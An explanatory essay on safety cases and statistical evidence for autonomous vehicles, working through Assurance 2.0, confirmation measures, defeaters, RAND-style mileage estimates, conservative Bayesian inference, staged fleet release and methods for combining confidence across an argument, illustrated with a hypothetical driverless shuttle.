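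The third claim covers the period that SACE leaves out. Wagner and Carlan attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims, which can show when a claim may have become false. Lagging indicators record harm or near misses, while leading indicators record earlier signs of trouble, such as how often the perception software fails. For the shuttle, one indicator could be the number of reversing trucks it meets in a day. If the safety case assumed one and the shuttle began to meet five, the company would know from the logs, before another truck hit the shuttle, that its risk estimate was out of date.

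These indicators also support a decision to start. A new fleet has not driven far enough to demonstrate a low injury rate, so Wagner and Carlan would allow it to begin based on sound engineering, validation, safety culture and close monitoring. This is a reasonable way to handle missing data, but early passengers then rely largely on the quality of the process. For example, one of the framework's lower-level claims is that verification conforms with MIL-STD-882E. An auditor can check conformance quite easily, but it does not establish how often the vehicle fails.

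### Assurance 2.0: making each step deductive

Wagner and Carlan accept that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the lower claims support the upper one without guaranteeing it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want arguments to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true. They think that doubts are harder to overlook in such an argument.

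The shuttle's first safety case used three goals to support the claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe: it stops for pedestrians, it deals with reversing vehicles, and the supervisor can halt it. All three could be true and the shuttle could still injure someone by closing a door on their arm. To make the step from the goals to the claim deductive, the author has to add a side claim that the case covers every way the shuttle could cause unacceptable harm, including combinations of these. If nobody can support this side claim yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder to mark the gap. This doesn't reduce the company's uncertainty about the hazards, but a reviewer can see where the uncertainty lies and challenge it.

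Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step in an argument: dividing a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, calculating a value, and connecting a claim to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend bringing in evidence in two stages. The evidence first supports a claim about what was measured, such as that the shuttle stopped in all 100 track tests. That claim then supports a more useful one, such as that the shuttle will stop on the loop. An author who writes these as separate steps has to explain why the track resembles the loop.

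Claims also need precise wording. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually do so if testers ignore its failures, so Bloomfield and Rushby change the claim to N successive tests without failure and no failures at any other time.

Assurance 2.0 requires the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its developers have searched for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Even when the argument is deductive, its conclusion can be no more certain than the evidence and side claims that support it. A case with many individually plausible premises may therefore deserve less confidence than any one of them, which is why some assessors try to calculate confidence for the whole argument.

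The standard is especially hard to meet for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Their 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems such as flight controls. On his page at SRI, a research institute in California, Rushby suggests using learned components only to build a model of the vehicle's surroundings. Conventional software would then use that model to choose the vehicle's actions. Engineers could generate a simulated street, compare it with the perception software's model, and obscure the lane markings until the two diverge. This would distinguish errors of perception from errors of driving. But the result would depend on how realistic the simulated street was, and Rushby calls his proposal highly speculative.

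Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) proposed a more immediate approach in argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory. They pair the learned component with a safety monitor that has separate guards to check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The case must show that the guards together catch enough of the component's errors and that they do not fail in the same conditions.

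### Weighing evidence against the opposite claim

Evidence can agree with a claim without giving much reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Among several confirmation measures that make this comparison, they single out one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

K = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

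Here *c* is the claim, *e* is the evidence, and P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. K is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, close to 0 for evidence that hardly distinguishes the claim from its opposite, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a result is correct. The testers thoroughly checked their oracle against an earlier version of the system, but some requirements have since changed. The check would have had the same result whether or not the oracle can judge the changed requirements. K is therefore zero, and the evidence is worthless for the new version unless someone can show that the changes don't matter.

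Suppose the claim about the shuttle is that it fails with no more than one child in 10,000 who steps out between parked cars. A shuttle that just meets this claim has a 99% chance of passing 100 realistic track tests in a row. K then depends on the tests and on how bad the shuttle would be if the claim were false:

| Evidence | If the claim is false, the shuttle fails with | P(e \| c) | P(e \| not c) | K |
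|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes with adult dummies in plain view | 1 child in 44 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 100 passes with child dummies between parked cars | 1 child in 44 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 100 passes with child dummies between parked cars | 1 child in 500 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The tests with adults provide almost no evidence for the claim, because a shuttle that often misses children could still be very good at seeing adults. An engineer who was 90% sure of the claim before the tests would still be 90% sure afterwards. If he reported only that final figure, the tests would look like good support for the claim.

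The other two rows use the same tests with child dummies. These tests give strong evidence that the shuttle is not terrible, but very little evidence that it is as good as the company claims rather than 20 times worse. The strength of the evidence depends on which alternative the engineer has in mind, and "the claim is false" covers both. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer rough judgements such as low, medium and high. Even a rough judgement requires the engineer to say how a bad shuttle would have performed in the same tests.

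### Defeaters and the doubts that remain

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of the case. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim. For example, all the child dummies may have worn bright coats. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, and the branch about reversing trucks has one. A tenth of real reversing trucks start less than ten metres from the shuttle, and at 10 kilometres an hour they reach it within 3.6 seconds. No perception software can give the driver a four-second warning in those cases. The company has to change the requirement or make the shuttle wait farther from the places where trucks reverse.

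In Assurance 2.0, the people writing the safety case record each defeater and their answer to it. They can also ask another team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job, because one serious defeater that nobody can answer is enough. The team could start from *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, in which Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected faults they had seen repeatedly in safety cases for autonomous vehicles.

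Some doubts will remain. In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of a system that tolerates two faults, which should be enough for any expected mission, though more could occur. The engineers have to estimate the likelihood and consequences of further faults, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and record the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds doubts about conditions outside the developer's control, which can change after the decision.

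The shuttle's company might worry about truck drivers who neither hear the horn nor look behind them. If one in 1,000 does neither, and one truck a day reverses towards the shuttle, a low-speed collision would happen about once every three years. The company could accept that risk. If traffic on the loop later rose to five such trucks a day, a collision would happen about once every 200 days, and the next reviewer could see from the written record which decision to reopen.

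### The confirmation-bias objection

A safety case requires engineers to show that their own system is safe, and people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has pressed this objection hardest, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and other papers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo those of Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. He found that the Nimrod's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had "missed the key dangers". The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork.

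*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes another of Leveson's arguments, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. This is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore work is dangerous under any rules and Britain required safety cases there because of the Piper Alpha disaster. A fair comparison would need similar installations under different regimes.

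The bias could affect regulators as well. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae attributed to Leveson the view that a safety case draws the regulator into the developer's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias. This was a fair question, because anyone who certifies a product under any system reads material from people who want approval. But it assumes that those engineers avoid the bias, and even if they do, their detailed standards may be the reason.

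Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern and designed much of Assurance 2.0 to counter it. Their confirmation measure, K, helps when the bias comes from carelessness. An engineer who has to ask whether a bad shuttle would also have passed the tests may notice that all the dummies were adults. The measure helps less when the engineer is already convinced that the shuttle is safe, because he chooses the bad shuttle to compare it with. He can raise K from 0.09 to 0.82 without running another test by assuming that the bad shuttle misses one child in 44 instead of one in 500.

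The search for defeaters has a similar weakness if the authors do it themselves. They may list 50 minor doubts, answer them all and overlook the one that matters, and the long list will make the case look more thorough. A countercase is a better answer because a second team builds it and succeeds by finding a flaw. Its members still need access to the raw data and freedom to report findings that embarrass their employer. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby listed countercases among the new parts of their method whose usefulness they had yet to evaluate.

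There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, although all three work at York and helped to write SACE. They reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers always write the case at the end of a project. But they found the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. It consists mostly of interviews and accounts of successful projects. They doubt that any company would pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers could compare the results. They propose instead to observe how engineers produce safety cases and to test rival explanations of how this work affects their decisions, including explanations in which it does harm.

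## Inferring failure rates from operation

An autonomous vehicle's record in service is the most direct evidence of how often it injures people, but a year of driving provides almost no information about rare harms. If injuries are rare, running the shuttle for a year and counting them would do little to test its safety case's claim that it injures fewer people per kilometre than human-driven buses.

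### The RAND calculation

Suppose a test car drives a million miles without killing anyone. A car as safe as the average American driver would do that about 99% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would do it about 90% of the time. The Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, K, is only 0.05 here, so the record barely helps to tell the two cars apart.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to do better. In 2013 American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Assume that every mile carries the same probability *p* of a fatal crash, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). For 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive until a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of such a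 clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries. For the shuttle, showing a rate of one injury per billion kilometres would take three billion kilometres without an injury. One shuttle travelling 100 kilometres a day would need about 82,000 years to cover that distance.

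The human fatality rate has changed little since 2013. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. Less serious crashes are much more common, so robotaxi fleets can already provide useful statistics on them.

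The 95% in this calculation means that a car more dangerous than a human driver would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a fatal crash. It is not the probability that the car is as safe as a human driver. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would also get through only 5% of the time, and even a car ten times safer would have a fatal crash before the end about a quarter of the time.

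### Counting what the assessor already knows

A company that has spent years verifying its emergency brakes has to drive the same 275 million miles as a company that has verified nothing. Bayesian inference can take the earlier work into account. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each possible failure rate seemed before the test, then raises or lowers the probability of each rate according to how well it predicts the test result.

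Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient prior distribution. When a test produces few or no failures, the shape of that distribution largely determines the result. Even a seemingly neutral uniform prior, which treats every rate from zero to one as equally likely, implies that, before the first mile, the car had a one in 92 million chance of being as safe as a human driver.

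Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice of a curve. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, start from two beliefs about the unknown probability X of a fatal crash per mile:

- With probability θ, X is no higher than ε, the goal that the engineers were trying to reach.
- X is certainly no lower than a tiny floor, p_l, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. They set it at 10⁻¹⁵.

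Infinitely many prior distributions fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that X is no higher than some bound *p*, where *p* is looser than ε. If the car has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, the search goes as follows:

1. Probability between ε and *p* would support the claim, so the least favourable prior has none there.
2. The prior must put a probability of θ at or below ε. A clean record is least likely at the highest of these rates, so the prior puts all of θ at ε itself, where the record raises it least.
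3. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above *p*. There it counts against the claim, and a clean record is more likely than at any higher rate.

The worst case therefore has only two possible failure rates. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in the claim after the test is

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting C equal to the confidence wanted, *c*, and solving for the distance gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

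Zhao and colleagues apply this to a company whose goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, so that ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The company wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and p − ε is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸. If the assessor was already 90% confident that the car met the goal, the logarithm is ln(0.95 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.9)), or 0.747, and the distance is 69 million miles. If the assessor was only 10% confident, the logarithm is ln(0.95 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.1)), or 5.14, and the distance is 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

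| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the goal has been met needs about the same driving distance as in the RAND calculation, and one who starts out 95% confident needs none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method because relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount.

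No amount of driving supports a bound tighter than ε. The assessor has said how likely X is to be below ε but not where below it, so all of that probability could lie at ε. In that case, a claim that X is below half of ε starts with a probability of zero, which Bayes' theorem cannot raise. A bound slightly looser than ε requires a very large number of miles, because p − ε is tiny. With 90% prior confidence, a bound 10% above ε takes about 69 billion fatality-free miles, compared with 25 billion by the RAND method.

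The least favourable prior also depends on which quantity the assessor wants to know. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against reusing the worst case for one quantity as the worst case for another. For the same assessor, with 90% prior confidence and only a million fatality-free miles, the two-point prior above gives an expected rate of about 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. That prior puts the bad outcome just above the human rate, but the assessor's beliefs also allow a much more dangerous car. The least favourable prior for the expected rate gives about 3.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 30 times as many.

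### After a fatal crash

If the car has *k* fatal crashes in *n* miles, the probability of this record at a rate of *x* is proportional to xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is highest when *x* is k/n. A crash is therefore evidence against extremely low rates as well as high ones, and this changes the least favourable prior. The assessor who was 90% sure that the car met its goal may have believed that it was almost perfect, with a rate at the floor p_l, but a single fatal crash makes that very hard to believe.

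One death raises the distance required for the human-level claim from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion if the floor is 10⁻¹⁵, or to about 920 million if it is 10⁻¹². The value of the floor, which the assessor probably chose without much thought, made no difference to the required distance until the crash.

The conservative method becomes harder to defend as the number of deaths rises. Zhao and colleagues (2019) consider a fleet with 43 deaths and a claim that it is 20% safer than human drivers. Supporting that claim takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with the conservative method. They argue that the difference protects the public from hidden optimism. But the larger figure comes from a prior in which the car is either nearly perfect or slightly worse than the claim, with nothing in between. Few assessors would believe that, and 43 deaths are enough to estimate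 the rate with ordinary statistics.

### New versions and new cities

After a fatal crash, the engineers would probably change the software, so the earlier miles would have been driven by a different version of the car. The same problem arises whenever a company updates its software or moves to another city. Companies tend to either reuse all the old evidence or discard it.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a compromise in which the assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed, those miles count in full when φ is 1, and the new version needs no further testing. It needs another 19 million miles when φ is 0.99 and 170 million when φ is 0.8.

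The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that it met a very demanding goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. If the company also has direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, it should use that evidence as well as the comparison.

A very good record for the old version can also make the new version harder to approve, an effect Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". After several billion miles without a death, the old version is probably close to perfect. The new version could then be much worse than the old one and still only slightly worse than a human driver. An assessor with some doubt about the update has to allow for that possibility, and more miles without a death by the old version don't help rule it out.

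In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through the winter and starts summer service unchanged. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so they set φ at 0.9. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little.

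These percentages look slightly too high. With no winter evidence, the problem reduces to the two-point formula, which gives 82.7% after 200 summer scenarios, and a worst-case calculation should not exceed that. Even on the published figures, a winter scenario counts for only about an eighth as much as a summer one.

### Failures that come in bursts

All these calculations assume that a failure in one mile or encounter does not affect the chance of a failure in the next. This assumption is often wrong. A low sun can blind the shuttle's camera for ten minutes, during which it may fail to detect one pedestrian after another.

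Suppose the shuttle fails on average once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. If they come in bursts of 100, a burst starts only once in 100,000 encounters, and that chance rises to 97%. Completing 3,000 encounters without a failure is therefore fairly strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000 if failures are independent, but almost no evidence against it if they come in such bursts.

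Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor doubts that failures are independent. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but can be dangerously optimistic.

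Salako and Zhao find that a long run without failures eventually lowers the assessor's confidence in the system if that confidence was too low before the test. One explanation is that a spotless record also fits a system whose rare failures come in long bursts. In some cases a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, perhaps because isolated failures are evidence against bursts. Failures are still undesirable, because Salako and Zhao also find that each additional one greatly increases the testing needed. The company could learn more by checking its logs for conditions, such as a low sun, that make repeated failures likely.

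The logs also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that coarse failure records can make even a conservative calculation too optimistic.

### Forecasts from Waymo's disengagements

Engineers testing a car fix faults as they find them, so they expect failures to become rarer. Reliability growth models use the distances between past failures to predict the distance to the next one. Fatal crashes are too rare for these models, but disengagements, in which control passes from the car to its human driver, are thousands of times more common.

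Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied such models to 51 months of disengagement reports that Waymo, the driverless-car company, had filed in California. The reports contained 528 disengagements but gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's miles. They repeated this to check that the placement did not affect the results.

Rather than trust any single model in advance, the analysts used every model after each disengagement to predict the distance to the next one, then compared the predictions with what happened. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Recalibration can reduce such errors. For example, if a model gives a 30% chance to events that happen half the time, the analyst adjusts its later predictions accordingly. After recalibration, the better models gave largely similar results,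 with a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles, meaning that the car had an even chance of driving that far without one.

A test manager can use this forecast to plan the next month's driving, but it is not evidence that the car is safe. Disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger that happens to cause no harm. Disengagements could fall simply because drivers pay less attention as the software improves. If regulators judged a company by its disengagement rate, the company would also have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

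The software updates cause another problem, because a downward trend over 500 failures does not guarantee that the latest update was an improvement. If that update made the car ten times more dangerous, the forecast would stay at 7,000 to 8,000 miles until another failure was recorded. A safety decision concerns the version about to go on the road, for which there may be no data yet.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest that a growth model could instead supply the prior for a conservative calculation. The analyst would first have to remove irrelevant disengagements from the data and add dangerous situations that nobody noticed. The model would also need a record of accurate predictions at 99% confidence, and researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

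### Releasing a fleet in stages

The company could start with one shuttle for a few months and use a clean record to justify running more shuttles for longer, so it doesn't need to prove on the first day that the shuttle will be safe for 25 years.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same reasoning for airliners. The Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might number only about 1,000. Those tests are far too few to support confidence in the type's whole service life, but together with the other assurance evidence they may be enough for the small number of aircraft that fly in the first six months. If those aircraft fly without a failure, their record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

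Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put numbers on this process, which they call confidence bootstrapping. The simplest version needs one prior belief, the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it has a fault, it causes a mishap with some unknown probability *q* per trip. After T trips without a mishap, the probability of another F trips without one is

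R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The assessor does not know *q*, so the method uses the value that makes R smallest. A very frequent fault would probably have shown itself already, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden. The worst fault lies between the two. The table shows how much prior confidence a company needs if it wants a 95% chance of no mishap:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed that there is no dangerous fault | Future calendar time as a multiple of past time, if the fleet grows steadily from zero |
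|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

With 92% prior confidence, two months without a mishap justify ten more months of operation with the same number of shuttles. That period is shorter if the company keeps adding shuttles. If the fleet grows at a constant rate, a year without a mishap justifies only about another year and a half.

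A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, and these 120 vehicle-months justify another 600 vehicle-months of operation. Those would last five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the factory starts delivering ten more vehicles a month. If it instead delivers three a month for the first year and then ten, the period never falls below about 15 months. The company can therefore choose a production rate that leaves it time to react.

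This version of the method best suits machines that do simple tasks in controlled places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. An independent monitor that stops the truck for any fixed obstacle might be simple enough for engineers to verify almost completely. Nobody can plausibly claim that an ordinary driverless car has no dangerous fault, but over a short period a very low failure rate has nearly the same effect as none. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during the trial. Each car-month without an accident then justifies three more. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, a total of 13 car-months. If there were no accidents, it could run the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

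Over longer periods, the assessor needs further evidence. An assessor who is initially confident only that the car has no more than one mishap in 1,000 trips cannot use this method to predict a lower rate, even after a billion trips without a mishap. Bishop and colleagues expect continuing simulation and verification to support tighter bounds as the fleet grows, but how far this would work is an open question.

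A single mishap reduces P to zero and ends the process, because a system without faults could not have caused it. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents by chance. A car that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident in its first ten million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. The method cannot yet distinguish a safe car that was unlucky from a dangerous one.

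Staged release also exposes passengers and pedestrians to the risks of testing, and the calculation limits those risks only if the prior is right. With P at 92%, the chance that a design fault ever causes a mishap is at most 8%, however long the shuttles run. If the true value of P is 50%, two months without a mishap support 95% confidence in less than two more weeks of mishap-free operation, so by planning ten more months the company is taking a much larger risk than it thinks. It should therefore also stop expanding if near misses, or a false assumption in the safety case, give it reason to doubt the prior.

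### How much the prior decides

The obvious objection to these methods is that their results depend mostly on the prior. Raising the assessor's initial confidence from 10% to 90% reduces the driving required by 407 million miles, and raising it to 95% removes the need for any driving. A company under pressure to launch therefore has a strong incentive to justify a prior of 90%.

The prior in the main example is also extremely ambitious, giving 90% confidence in a car that kills someone no more than once in nine billion miles. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest basing such confidence on what share of similar systems that passed similar verification later proved free of safety faults. For a driverless car, that would require several similar systems that had each driven billions of miles. Simulated miles can help, but only if the simulator accurately models events so rare that nobody has observed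 them on the road.

Defenders of the method reply that engineers use such beliefs anyway. No company puts a car on a public road unless it already thinks the car is reasonably safe, and the RAND calculation leaves that judgement out. Writing it down as θ and ε lets a regulator ask for the evidence and see how much the answer changes if θ is 80% instead of 90%. The worst-case prior also prevents the assessor from adding favourable assumptions through the shape of the prior distribution. Bishop and colleagues say that their version does not "create evidence out of thin air". In their table, a company that wants to predict far beyond its past operation needs nearly as much confidence before the test as after it.

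This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues (2019) themselves say that nobody has yet solved the problem of justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. For fatal crashes, a regulator can mainly use the method to see how much of the case depends on work done before the road test.

It is more useful where failures are less serious and the target is lower. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that its shuttle stops needlessly no more than once in 1,000 kilometres, and an assessor is already 90% confident, from track tests and simulation, that it does so no more than once in 10,000. The shuttle then needs to drive about 830 kilometres without a needless stop, whereas the RAND method would require about 3,000. That takes nine days, and the company could also check the assessor's prior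 by running the shuttle for a year.

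## Computing confidence in the whole argument

An assessor can be fairly sure of each claim in a safety case and still doubt that all of them are true. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, the assessor gives each a probability of 0.95, and the doubts about them are independent. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Real cases are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published cases with between 94 and 188 claims each. Under the same assumptions, the probability that every claim is true would be below 1% even for the smallest of these.

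Multiplication is right only if the argument needs every claim and the doubts are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work out what happens under other assumptions. They take three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| How the three claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, and the doubts may be related in any way | Add up the doubts and subtract from one | 0.55 |
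| All needed, with independent doubts | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Average the confidences | 0.85 |
| All support the same conclusion, and the weaker two add nothing new | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| All support the same conclusion, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts and subtract from one | 0.997 |

Unlike the product, the average is the chance that the argument is right about a randomly chosen part of the risk. With ten claims at 0.95, the average is still 0.95, but there is a 40% chance that at least one claim is false.

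A calculus is a set of rules for computing support for a claim from the support for its parts. A small argument about the shuttle can be worked by hand in several of them. Its top claim is that the shuttle meets its injury target without the attendant. The capability branch claims that the software mishandles no more than one hazardous situation in 10,000. The intervention branch claims that the remote supervisor stops at least nine in ten of those errors in time. The company has tested the software thoroughly but has staged few trials of the remote stop, so an assessor divides his judgement like this:

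| Claim | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Intervention | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Ordinary probability has no separate value for the undecided part. If the assessor splits it evenly, the two claims have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.75, and the probability that both are true is 0.705.

### Bayesian belief networks

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows running from each statement to those that depend on it. The assessor gives every statement a conditional table, which contains the probability that the statement is true for each combination of the statements it depends on. The shuttle's top claim needs a table with four rows:

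| Capability claim | Intervention claim | Probability of this combination | Probability that the shuttle then meets its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.705 | 0.98 |
| True | False | 0.235 | 0.20 |
| False | True | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| False | False | 0.015 | 0 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 0.74. This is higher than 0.705 because the shuttle might still meet its target if one claim were false, for instance if the supervisor stopped only 85% of the errors but the software made fewer errors than claimed.

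An assessor can also use a network to reason backwards. If the shuttle missed its target, the probability that the intervention claim was false would rise from 25% to 79%. The probability that the capability claim was false would rise only from 6% to 22%, so the company would know to look at the control room first. If fog could defeat both the cameras and the supervisor, the assessor could add fog to the diagram with an arrow to each claim.

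The tables grow quickly. A claim that depends on ten yes-or-no claims needs 1,024 rows, and if each has five grades instead of two, it needs almost ten million. Nobody can estimate so many probabilities. Hobbs and Lloyd's version, one of the three methods that Diemert and Weber compare, therefore replaces the table with a simple formula. The assessor chooses whether the claim needs all its supporting claims or any one of them, gives each supporting claim a weight, and adds one figure for the doubt that they leave unexplained. Ten supporting claims therefore require 12 choices. But the formula that requires all the claims cannot express an interaction between two of them, such as when the shuttle can lose either of two sensors but not both.

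Errors can also occur with small tables. Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for the claim that a program is correct because it passed its tests. The test result depends on whether the program is correct and whether the test oracle is faulty. They report that an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing, but their printed tables imply about 14%. The published result follows if an incorrect program passes a faulty oracle 86% of the time, but the printed entry is 30%. Changing this one entry, out of four in the table, more than doubles the result. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they invented the probabilities, and they value such networks mainly for finding out which entries matter.

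### Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory lets assessors leave part of their judgement undecided. They distribute a total mass of one over sets of possibilities. Mass on the set "true or false" represents evidence that favours neither. Belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply it, and plausibility is one minus the belief that the claim is false. The shuttle's intervention claim has a belief of 0.60 and a plausibility of 0.90.

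If the two branches are independent, the belief that both claims are true is 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.54. The belief that at least one is false is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or about 0.12. The remaining 0.34 is undecided. The assessor can therefore report a range from 0.54 to 0.88 instead of the single value 0.705, so that readers can see the evidence is thin.

The theory also has a rule, Dempster's rule, for combining two independent sources on the same question. For sources with masses m₁ and m₂, the combined mass on a set A is

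m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all sets B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Here K is the conflict, the sum of all products for which B and C share no elements. The rule discards those products and scales up the rest so that they add to one.

Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 that this scaling can make a diagnosis certain when both doctors thought it nearly impossible. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The conflict is the remaining 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which is also 0.0001, and gives the tumour a belief of 1.

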